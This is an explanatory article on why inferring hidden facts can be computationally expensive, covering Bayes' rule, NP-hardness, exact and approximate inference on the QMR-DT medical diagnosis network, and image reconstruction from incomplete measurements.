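# The computational cost of inferring hidden facts from limited data

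## What it takes to infer a hidden fact: evidence, prior knowledge and computation

In statistics, inference means reasoning from what someone can observe to what they cannot. A doctor might infer which infection is causing a fever, or a code-breaker might infer the key to a scrambled message. Both need observations that depend on the hidden fact, some prior idea of which answers are plausible, and enough computation to work through the candidates. More of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, a doctor who knows which illness is going around town needs fewer tests.

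A much-discussed claim about artificial intelligence is that a very capable system could infer hidden facts from very little evidence. In one well-known version, it could infer the laws of physics from three frames of a falling apple. The reasoning is that people leave most of the information in their observations unused, and a better reasoner would use most of it. How far this is true depends on what is scarce in a given problem, because greater intelligence can make up for some shortages but not others.

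### Bayes' rule

The standard account of how evidence should change belief is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. It starts from a prior, the probabilities that someone gives to the possible answers before seeing the observations. It ends with a posterior, the probabilities of the same answers once the observations are taken into account. Between the two stands the likelihood, which is the probability of those observations if a given answer were true:

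$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{observations}) = \frac{P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{observations} \mid \text{cause})}{\text{the sum of that same product over all causes}}$$

Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic knows from experience that the cause is a flat battery 50% of the time, an empty tank 30% of the time and a faulty starter motor 20% of the time, and that exactly one of these is to blame. The mechanic notices that the headlights are dim and that turning the key makes a clicking sound.

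| Cause | Prior | Chance of dim lights | Chance of clicking | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 93.0% |
| Empty tank | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| Faulty starter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 5.6% |

The products add up to 0.215, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column. (Multiplying the two chances together assumes that, once the cause is fixed, the lights tell the mechanic nothing further about the clicking.)

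The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the owner mentions that the starter has been failing for weeks, and the mechanic begins instead with 10% for the battery, 10% for the tank and 80% for the starter. After the same two observations, the probability is 54% for the starter and 45% for the battery. A cause that the mechanic never considered, such as a corroded cable, effectively has a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the mechanic observes.

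The table has only three rows because exactly one thing was wrong. If any of the car's parts might be faulty, alone or in combination, each part is a yes-or-no unknown, and adding a part doubles the number of combinations. With $n$ parts, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule has $2^n$ terms, one for each combination. That is 8 terms for 3 parts, about a million for 20, and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300.

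The sum is easy to compute if the parts fail independently and each has its own warning light that responds to nothing else. It then splits into $n$ separate sums of two terms, so 300 parts take 300 trivial calculations. The difficulty comes from observations that depend on many unknowns at once. For example, an engine can stall because of a fault in the fuel supply, the spark or the air intake, so anything the mechanic learns about one of them changes the probability of faults in the others.

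### Bits of evidence

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of one answer against another. Dim headlights are eight times as likely with a flat battery as with a faulty starter, which is three doublings, so they provide three bits in favour of the battery. The clicking is slightly more likely with a faulty starter, so it subtracts about a quarter of a bit. Bits are convenient because they can be added where probabilities would have to be multiplied. The owner's remark about the failing starter put the odds at eight to one against the battery, and the three bits from the headlights exactly cancelled it.

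Bits also measure uncertainty. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so identifying one item among a million takes about 20 bits, and identifying one person among everyone alive takes about 33.

Storage is also measured in bits, which causes confusion. A five-megabyte photograph of the car takes up 40 million bits on a disk, but it may hold almost no information about whether the tank is empty, because the car looks the same from outside either way. A glance at a working fuel gauge nearly settles the question. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer has one bit of uncertainty, so no file can hold more than one bit of information about it. A thousand more photographs of the same dim headlights add little, because they repeat the same observation.

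This counting assumes unlimited computation. A set of observations can contain enough information to determine the answer even when there is no practical way to compute it.

### How running time grows

Computer scientists describe how long a method takes by how its number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the problem. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows as a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. In exponential time, it is multiplied by a constant factor each time $n$ increases by one, as with $2^n$. When $n$ rises from 10 to 100, an $n^2$ method needs 100 times as many steps and a $2^n$ method needs $2^{90}$ times as many, according to DeepTech's *AI的下一个数学突破会是密码学的噩梦吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and cryptography. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the times are as follows.

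| $n$ | $n^2$ steps | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Better hardware makes little difference to the last column. A machine a thousand times faster lets an $n^3$ method handle problems ten times as large, but it raises the largest $n$ a $2^n$ method can handle by only about ten, for example from 60 to 70. This is why "fast" usually means polynomial time in the theory of computation.

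### NP-hard problems

Many puzzles are slow to solve but quick to check. Solving a Sudoku can be painstaking, for example, but checking a completed grid takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem.

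The usual example is 3-SAT, which 许悦 (2026) describes in terms of switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

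Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general because this puzzle, 3-SAT, is a special case of it. Suppose a fair coin sets each of $n$ switches, so that every setting has a prior of $1/2^n$, and we observe only that all the rules hold. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then the number of satisfying settings divided by $2^n$. It is above zero exactly when some setting satisfies all the rules, so a method that could always compute it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

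In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, with proofs that their AI models found. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as a polynomial times $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, so the method takes less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time. Both this method and the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also count the satisfying settings, which is what the sum in Bayes' rule requires.

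None of this helps the mechanic. Using OpenAI's own parameters, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its method stops being a plain search through all the settings only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (a clause is one rule), far more than any computer's memory could hold. Statements about growth describe what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, so they can be true but irrelevant at every size anyone will meet.

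### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness also describes the worst case, because it concerns methods that must work on every possible instance. In the average-case setting, a method need only work for most random inputs drawn from a specific distribution (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*).

The difference is large in practice. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Engineers also routinely solve 3-SAT problems when they check software or look for security flaws. Their programs exploit regularities in the instances that arise in ordinary work. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026),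 expects that the new theoretical method will never beat these programs.

So we can conclude little from a proof of NP-hardness about whether a particular hidden fact is feasible to infer, because that depends on where the instance came from. The designer of a code chooses keys to be hard to infer, but a patient's illness arises without any such intent.

Cryptographers want one-way functions, which are fast to compute but which no fast method can invert on typical inputs. Multiplying primes is the familiar candidate. Anyone can work out that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone who has only 8,633 and tries the primes in order reaches 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt. Adding two digits to the product makes the range to search about ten times larger. Mathematicians have much better methods than this, but according to DeepTech's article, the problem still had no efficient solution at the end of November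 2026. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the problem being hard.

Factoring a whole number is an unusual inference problem because the evidence is complete and free of noise. The number has only one set of prime factors, so finding them requires only computation.

### How much of this anyone has proved

Researchers believe that one-way functions exist but haven't proved it, and the same is true of nearly everything else about computational hardness. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971, and Basu and Sabin reported on 28 November 2026 that it was still unsettled. Wein points out that proving that no polynomial-time method exists for the usual problems of statistical inference would settle it, so researchers instead prove conditional results, showing that one problem is hard if another is. Even a proof that P differs from NP would establish only worst-case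 hardness, and nobody knows how to derive from that the average-case hardness of typical inference problems or the existence of one-way functions.

Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives two reasons to think that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast method for 3-SAT and related problems and failed, and a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for everything in NP. He finds the second reason more persuasive, and he is right, because long failure was also evidence for the exponential-time hypothesis. Researchers had found faster methods for 3-SAT, but all of them still took exponential time, until the AI models found one that did not in October 2026.

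In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody was likely to disprove the field's stronger assumptions soon, including a strengthened form of the exponential-time hypothesis. That form was disproved ten years later. The recent upheaval has done little to weaken the case for P ≠ NP itself. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% in November, when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

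### Three ways for an inference to fail

The data may not determine the answer. If two causes make every available observation equally probable, the likelihoods cancel and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and further calculation can't change them. A mechanic who heard the clicking but never saw the headlights would be close to this position when deciding between a bad battery and a bad starter. A different observation, such as a voltmeter reading across the battery, would help.

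Data can determine an answer that would take too much computation to find. The product of two large primes, for example, determines the primes, but no known method can recover them in a practical time. Measuring the product again would not help, but a better method, much more hardware or accepting an approximate answer might. In some problems, more data also reduce the computation needed. A statistical-computational gap is the range of data sizes where the data suffice to determine the answer but no fast method of finding it is known.

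The prior may also be wrong. Most of the theory leaves this possibility out. Wein's survey, for example, concentrates on problems in which the statistician knows the full distribution that generated the data, which real investigators seldom know. A wrong prior is harder to notice than a lack of data or computation, because it can produce a confident and precise result. Data that cannot settle a question usually leave the posterior spread over several answers, and a search that needs too much computation does not finish. If the car's starter has been failing for weeks and the mechanic has not heard about it, the table still gives 93% for the battery, and every multiplication in it is correct. Further independent observations will normally overcome a prior that only gives the listed causes the wrong weights, because the prior enters the calculation once and each observation adds its own bits.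 However, no number of observations will identify a cause that was not on the list, such as the corroded cable.

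## Diagnosing diseases from symptoms

Doctors face a harder version of the mechanic's problem, because a patient can have several diseases at once. In the late 1980s, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere set out to apply Bayes' rule to internal medicine without assuming that a patient had only one disease. They rebuilt Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program that ranked diagnoses by rules of thumb, as a probability model called QMR-DT (DT for "decision-theoretic"). It covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, meaning anything a doctor can observe, such as a symptom or a test result. Researchers went on to test inference methods on QMR-DT, and their results show in some detail where exact calculation required too much computation and how well less demanding methods did.

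### A network of causes and effects

QMR-DT is a Bayesian network, which is a graph whose nodes are unknowns and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A node without parents has only a prior. To get the probability of a complete state of affairs, one multiplies together one entry from each table:

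$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

QMR-DT has about 40,000 arrows, all running from diseases to findings. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (1991) describes the model, whose probabilities come from QMR's existing disease profiles and ratings of findings, and from US hospital-discharge statistics.

Some findings have as many as 150 possible causes. A full table for one of these would need $2^{150}$ rows, or about $10^{45}$, which nobody could fill in or store. QMR-DT avoids this with a formula called noisy-OR, which needs only one number per arrow. Let $q_j$ be the probability that disease $j$, if present, would cause the finding by itself. The finding is absent only if every disease that is present fails to cause it, and the formula treats these failures as independent:

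$$P(\text{finding absent} \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) = (1-q_0)\prod_{j}(1-q_j)^{d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is 1 if the patient has disease $j$ and 0 otherwise. The "leak" $q_0$ is the chance that something outside the model causes the finding.

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of patients have disease A, which causes fever with probability 0.8, and that 5% have disease B, which causes fever with probability 0.6. The diseases occur independently and nothing else causes fever. If a patient has both, the chance of no fever is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. For a patient with a fever, Bayes' rule gives:

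| Diseases present | Prior | Chance of fever | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.855 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A only | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.0760 | 70.6% |
| B only | 0.045 | 0.60 | 0.0270 | 25.1% |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.0046 | 4.3% |

The patient has A with probability 75% and B with probability 29%. If a test then confirms A, the probability of B falls to 5.7%, barely above its prior, because A already explains the fever. The two diseases were independent until the fever was observed. A normal temperature would have lowered the probability of each disease to about 2% and left them independent.

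### Exact diagnosis with Quickscore

With 600 diseases the table would have $2^{600}$ rows, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$. David Heckerman found a way to avoid most of this work, which he called Quickscore and described in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989). It relies on the fact that absent findings do not connect diseases. The probability of no fever is a product with one factor per disease:

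$$(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2)(0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.4) = 0.92 \times 0.97 = 0.8924$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.1076, which is the total of the "Product" column, and with 600 diseases it would take only 600 factors. If the patient also has a cough, the probability of both findings is

$$1 - P(\text{no fever}) - P(\text{no cough}) + P(\text{neither})$$

and again each term is a simple product over the diseases. Two findings need four terms, three need eight, and $k$ findings need $2^k$. To get the posterior probability of a disease, one repeats the calculation with that disease assumed present, and divides.

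Heckerman's estimate of the cost also includes a factor for the number of absent findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999), Jaakkola and Jordan point out that absent findings can go into the priors beforehand at little cost, which leaves a running time proportional to the number of diseases times $2^k$. For 600 diseases, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, that gives:

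| Positive findings | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600,000 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 20 | 600 million | 0.6 seconds |
| 36 | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | 11 hours |
| 40 | $7 \times 10^{14}$ | 8 days |
| 61 | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 44,000 years |

The table includes rows for 36 and 61 positive findings because those were the median and maximum in a set of 48 cases from conferences where physicians discuss difficult diagnoses. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. Ordinary cases were easier, and Heckerman could usually score nine positive findings in under a minute on a Macintosh II.

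Faster hardware has since cut the running time considerably. At $10^{15}$ steps a second, even the case with 61 findings would take about 16 days. Quickscore can also lose precision because it adds and subtracts terms of ordinary size to reach a result that may be tiny. Heckerman's computer kept about 19 decimal digits, so the results became unreliable once the probability of the findings fell below about $10^{-19}$, which typically happened with more than 15 positive findings. Keeping more digits fixes this but makes each step slower.

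In this problem, extra evidence can make the computation harder. Each new symptom may narrow down the diagnosis, but it also doubles the time needed to work out by how much.

### Why tree-like networks are cheap

Quickscore exploits the noisy-OR formula, but a more general way to save work is to exploit the shape of the graph. Suppose 600 yes-or-no unknowns form a chain, with each one affecting only the next. Starting at one end, we sum over the two values of the first unknown and store the result as a two-entry table for its neighbour. Repeating this along the chain takes a few thousand steps, although the chain has $2^{600}$ possible states. The same procedure works on a branching tree, starting from the tips.

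In a denser graph, removing an unknown leaves a table over everything it was linked to, which can be enormous. Treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any unknown has when we remove it, if we remove the unknowns in the best possible order. (In a Bayesian network, we first link any two causes of the same effect, since observing the effect connects them.) A tree has a treewidth of 1. Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* gives the running time as roughly $c^{w} \times n$, for $n$ unknowns with $c$ possible values each and treewidth $w$. The running time therefore grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of unknowns.

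The QMR-DT network is far from being a tree, because a positive finding links all its possible causes to each other. Jaakkola and Jordan found that, in the 48 difficult cases, the largest group of mutually linked nodes had a median size of 151.5. For a group of that size, general methods would need tables with more than $10^{45}$ entries.

Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) describes low treewidth as both sufficient and necessary for fast exact inference, provided that each unknown has few possible values. Low treewidth is still sufficient, but the 2010 proof that it is necessary assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which the AI-generated proofs of October 2026 refuted. Still, nobody has a polynomial-time method for dense networks in general.

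### The hardness proofs

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof writes the 3-SAT puzzle as a network, which makes 3-SAT a special case of inference, as it was for Bayes' rule. Each switch becomes a node with no parents and a 50% chance of being on. Each logical operation in the puzzle (and, or, not) becomes a node whose table computes that operation on its parents. The last node is true exactly when all the rules hold.

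Kwisthout illustrates the construction with three switches and two rules, which are that neither of the first two switches is on and that the third is off. One of the eight possible settings satisfies both rules, so the last node has a probability of 1/8. If no setting satisfied them, that probability would be zero. The network is only about as large as the puzzle, and its tables are all tiny.

That network has many layers, while QMR-DT has two. But Kwisthout and de Campos report in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks* that even in a two-layer network where every effect is a plain "or" of its causes, deciding whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

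In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probability of one thing given another is NP-hard, for any guaranteed error below 0.5. This holds even if only one node has been observed and no node has more than three parents. Answering "0.5" to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the theorem covers every error guarantee that improves on this.

Even an estimate this crude would let us solve 3-SAT puzzles. In the network for a puzzle, we assume that the last node is true and estimate the probability that the first switch is on. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some satisfying setting has the switch on. Otherwise the true probability is below one, so some satisfying setting has it off. We fix the switch accordingly and repeat with the next one. After $n$ estimates, every switch is set, and the rules are satisfied if any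 setting can satisfy them.

According to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013), no fast randomised method can achieve such accuracy with high probability either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method.

Inference is hard here because it has to condition on evidence. If nothing has been observed, we can easily estimate a probability to within, say, 0.01 by simulating the network many times, setting causes before effects, and counting how often the event occurs. To account for evidence this way, we have to discard every simulation that doesn't match it, so less probable evidence requires more simulations. This makes the method infeasible for QMR-DT. At Heckerman's figure of $10^{-19}$ for the probability of the findings, we would have to simulate about $10^{19}$ patients to find one with the right symptoms.

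### How approximate methods did on QMR-DT

Likelihood weighting is a less wasteful kind of sampling. It simulates only the diseases, and weights each simulated patient by the probability that those diseases would produce the observed findings. Jaakkola and Jordan compared their own method with an improved version of likelihood weighting, which steers the simulation towards combinations of diseases that have already received high weights.

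Their variational method replaces a difficult calculation with an easy one, then adjusts the easy one to be as close as possible. In QMR-DT, the positive findings make the calculation difficult. If $\theta_j = -\log(1-q_j)$, the probability of a positive finding is $1 - e^{-x}$, where $x$ is $\theta_0$ plus the sum of $\theta_j$ over the diseases present. The logarithm of this probability is a concave function of $x$, so any tangent to it lies above it everywhere else. Replacing the logarithm with a tangent gives an upper bound on the probability that splits into one factor per disease, as the probability of an absent finding does. The method chooses the slope of each tangent to make the overall bound as tight as possible. It then restores the exact formula for the findings where the tangent fits worst, usually 8 or 12 of them, and runs Quickscore on those.

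Four of the 48 cases had 20 or fewer positive findings, so exact answers were available. For the rest, the best reference was two sampling runs of 400,000 samples each, which often disagreed with each other. Jaakkola and Jordan kept the 24 cases in which both runs fell roughly within the variational bounds. They then measured how far down a method's ranking a doctor would have to read to find all of the 20 most probable diseases.

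| Cases | Method | Time per case | Diseases to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with exact answers | Quickscore | 26.9 seconds | 20 |
| 4 with exact answers | Variational, 8 findings exact | 0.11 seconds | 23 |
| 24 selected | Variational, 12 findings exact | 0.29 seconds | 30 |
| 24 selected | Likelihood weighting | 8.83 seconds | 70 |

The results on the four solvable cases are strong evidence for the variational method. Using only the eight exact findings and ignoring the others would have meant reading through more than 50 diseases, so the straight-line bounds made a real difference. The evidence from the 24 cases is weaker because the variational method was also used to help choose them. The method can also provide guaranteed upper and lower limits on each disease's probability, but these were less useful. Across all 48 cases, the limits were tight for about a third of the diseases and uninformative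 for nearly half.

Belief propagation did worse. Each node repeatedly sends each neighbour a message, a set of probabilities computed from the messages its other neighbours sent. On a tree, the messages converge to the exact answer. On a graph with loops, the same evidence can travel round a loop and be counted again. People still use the method on such graphs, where it is called loopy belief propagation, because it decodes some error-correcting codes extremely well.

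In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested the method on four networks. On two artificial networks and on ALARM, a real network for monitoring patients in intensive care, it settled on accurate answers within about 15 rounds on average. On QMR-DT it failed in all four cases where exact answers were available. The probabilities of nearly all the diseases flipped back and forth between two values, and averaging the two values gave poor results. Damping the changes between rounds usually stopped the flipping, but in several cases the method then settled on wrong answers.

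The method's failure to settle appears to come from the model's probabilities more than from its graph. Most diseases in QMR-DT have a prior of around one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced only these priors with random ones between 0 and 1, the method settled in all four cases and agreed closely with Quickscore. They suspected that the method fails when there are many positive findings that are improbable under the model, but a test on another network did not support this. In practice, users can at least see when the method fails, because its estimates keep changing.

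### Does approximation escape the hardness?

Many cognitive scientists model human thought as Bayesian inference. Critics object that the brain could not carry out the NP-hard calculations this requires, and a common reply is that the brain only approximates them. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that approximation is not generally fast either. Its main example is finding the most probable explanation, which in medicine would be the most probable combination of diseases. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one nearly as probable, or even one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold such as 1%.

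Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish three meanings of "approximate": an answer can be almost as probable as the best one, resemble the best one, or be likely to be the best one. The difference matters for a patient because a combination of diseases could be nearly as probable as the right one but share no disease with it.

Others reply that these theorems concern the worst case. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (1992) accepts that both exact and approximate inference are hard, but argues that researchers can still cut running times by finding the troublesome parts of a particular network and simplifying them. Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding that exact and approximate inference are equally hard. They note that engineers can rarely solve the equations of fluid mechanics exactly, but have approximations that work well for many kinds of flow.

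The networks in the hardness proofs contain probabilities of 0 and 1 because their nodes compute logical functions. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. The method requires that a node's parents can change the probability of each of its values only by a limited factor, and that few nodes have been observed. QMR-DT meets neither condition, because the chance of fever in the fever example ranges from 0 to 0.92 depending on the diseases, and the difficult cases have dozens of findings.

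The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kwisthout and colleagues agree that approximate methods often run fast and do well, but they want anyone who relies on this to say which kinds of network it holds for. Experience with QMR-DT suggests that they are right. Murphy and colleagues tested loopy belief propagation on two real medical networks and it worked on only one, which they could not have predicted from the hardness theorems. They also could not have predicted from the theorems that the variational method would produce useful rankings in under a second.

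### Neural networks as inference engines

Methods like these repeat the inference for every patient. Amortised inference avoids this. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes it as training a neural network once to map data directly to an approximate posterior, then reusing the network with negligible computation. Training examples are easy to produce because simulating diseases and then symptoms is fast, even when inferring diseases from symptoms is slow. Some of these networks sample from the posterior, as image models do when they reconstruct a picture from partial measurements.

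*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises experiments by Reuter and colleagues on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. After training on many synthetic datasets, the transformers often produced results close to those of long sampling runs, including on data unlike their training data. The experiments used standard statistical models for which good reference answers existed, so they did not cover the cases where other methods fail.

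The same limitation affects *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), which tested networks of 10 to 1,000 nodes. The error of one of its neural methods rose only from 0.063 to 0.085, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement). A standard sampler's error had reached 0.215 at 100 nodes, and the sampler ran out of time at 500. But an exact method also completed runs at 1,000 nodes, with an error of 0.078, so the networks must have been much less densely connected than QMR-DT. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) argues that a transformer in effect carries out belief propagation, but its small experiment used a graph on which a single round of belief propagation is exact. If the argument is correct, belief propagation's failures on QMR-DT are a reason to expect transformers to have trouble on harder graphs.

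General-purpose language models can also attempt the calculation directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested several of them on updating probabilities as evidence came in, for example in a game of twenty questions. When the models had to state the probabilities immediately, they did badly, and the final accuracy of the weaker ones fell close to zero. Letting them reason first brought their answers much closer to the correct posterior in all three models tested this way, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, made mostly consistent updates for up to ten experiments. The models already had the evidence when they answered badly, so their errors came from too little computation.

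### Making the model simpler

Researchers can also reduce the computation by changing the model. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a system that interviews patients about their symptoms, uses noisy-OR but assumes that one disease is mainly responsible. With 600 diseases, it therefore compares 600 possibilities instead of $2^{600}$. In the fever example, ruling out the combination of A and B changes their probabilities only from 75% and 29% to 74% and 26%, because few patients have both. The assumption causes a larger error once a test confirms A, because the probability of B then becomes zero when it should be 5.7%. The assumption is least suited to the cases that Quickscore could not handle, since these generally involved several diseases.

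Heckerman lists QMR-DT's own simplifications. It treats every disease as present or absent, with no degrees of severity. It treats diseases as independent, although some cause others. It also has no arrows from findings to diseases, although a history of alcoholism makes cirrhosis more likely. He thought a richer model could represent most of what QMR-DT leaves out, but Quickscore would not easily extend to it. Two-layer noisy-OR networks are still used where their assumptions fit naturally. *NORI* (2026) uses them to infer which proteins a sample contains from the fragments an instrument detects. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, so the software relies on fast approximate inference.

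## Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave patterns of many widths and directions are present in an image of the body, and software works out the image from these measurements. Measuring every pattern is slow, so hospitals often skip many of them. Recovering an image from indirect or incomplete measurements is an inverse problem, as is filling in the part of a photograph that a thumb covered.

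The same equation describes both:

$$y = Ax + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ pixel values, $y$ is the list of $m$ measurements, and $A$ is an $m \times n$ table of numbers that describes the instrument. Each measurement is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a small random error. For the photograph, each row of $A$ picks out one visible pixel. For the scanner, each row is a wave pattern, and the scanner records both the wave's strength and the position of its crests (its phase), whereas X-ray measurements of crystals record only the strength.

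### The null space

Suppose an image has two pixels and we measure only their sum, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8, or 10 and 0. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount never changes the measurement.

Changes like this make up the null space of $A$, the set of all $v$ with $Av = 0$. For any such $v$, $A(x+v) = Ax$, so the images $x$ and $x+v$ give the same data. In the photograph, the null space consists of every change confined to the area the thumb covers. The null space has at least $n - m$ dimensions. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 65,536 unknowns, so with a quarter as many measurements there are at least 49,152 independent ways to change it without changing the data.

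Choosing between images that fit the measurements equally well requires a prior. *Sparse Scheduled Diffusion Guidance for Inverse Problems* (2026) illustrates this with an unknown point on a plane. One measurement narrows the point down to a line, and the prior consists of four clusters, so the plausible answers lie where the line passes through a cluster.

Noise can also hide parts of the image that the instrument does measure. In *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026) split the problem into separate directions, each with its own signal-to-noise ratio. A blurred photograph, for example, records broad shapes well and fine texture only faintly. Their method relies on the data where the signal is strong and on the prior elsewhere.

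### Priors that keep the computation cheap

The easiest prior to compute with is a Gaussian, or bell curve. If the noise is Gaussian too, so is the posterior, and a formula gives it exactly. Lee, Xu and Chi (2026), in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, use the version for independent pixels with mean 0 and variance $T$, and noise of variance $a$. The posterior covariance and mean are

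$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{I}{T} + \frac{A^\top A}{a}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\Sigma A^\top y}{a}$$

Suppose the two pixels each have variance 1, and we measure their sum with noise of variance 0.01. Before the measurement, the sum and the difference of the pixels both have variance 2. The measurement reduces the variance of the sum to about 0.01 and leaves the variance of the difference at 2.

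The standard way to invert the matrix takes about $n^3$ steps, which for 65,536 pixels means about three days at a billion steps a second. Much faster methods exist when $A$ has a regular structure. Some problems are also manageable when the measurements are not simple sums. *Global polynomial-time estimation in statistical nonlinear inverse problems via generalized stability* (2026) gives polynomial-time guarantees, under smoothness assumptions, for inferring how permeable a material is from the pressure of fluid flowing through it. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so if an edge could be in either of two places, a Gaussian prior can only produce a blur that covers both.

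Compressed sensing uses a different prior. It assumes that the image is sparse, meaning that only a few numbers are needed to describe it in a suitable form, such as a sum of small localised ripples called wavelets. If 10 numbers out of 1,000 are non-zero, there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of positions for them, and trying a billion sets a second would take 8 million years. Compressed sensing avoids this search by picking, from all the images that fit the data, the one whose numbers have the smallest total absolute value.

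For example, suppose we know only that $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$. Minimising the sum of squares gives $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, but minimising the sum of absolute values gives $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, which is sparse. The calculation is fast because the quantity it minimises is convex, so a method that keeps reducing that quantity can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

According to Lee and colleagues, if the measurements are suitably random, the number required is roughly proportional to the number of non-zero values, ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed measurement patterns, a comparable guarantee requires roughly the square of the number of non-zero values. Compressed sensing suits MRI because each wave pattern crosses the whole image, so every feature affects many measurements. It is much less useful for the covered photograph, because an object entirely under the thumb affects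 no measurements.

Black-and-white images allow an exact solution with a different kind of prior. Suppose noise has flipped some pixels on a scanned page, and we expect neighbouring pixels to match. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior gives a penalty for each pixel that differs from the scan and another for each pair of neighbours that differ from each other. The most probable page has the lowest total penalty. If the penalties are 1 and 0.7, and three pixels in a row read black, white, black, then leaving them alone gives a total of 1.4 and making all three black gives 1, so the restored row is all black.

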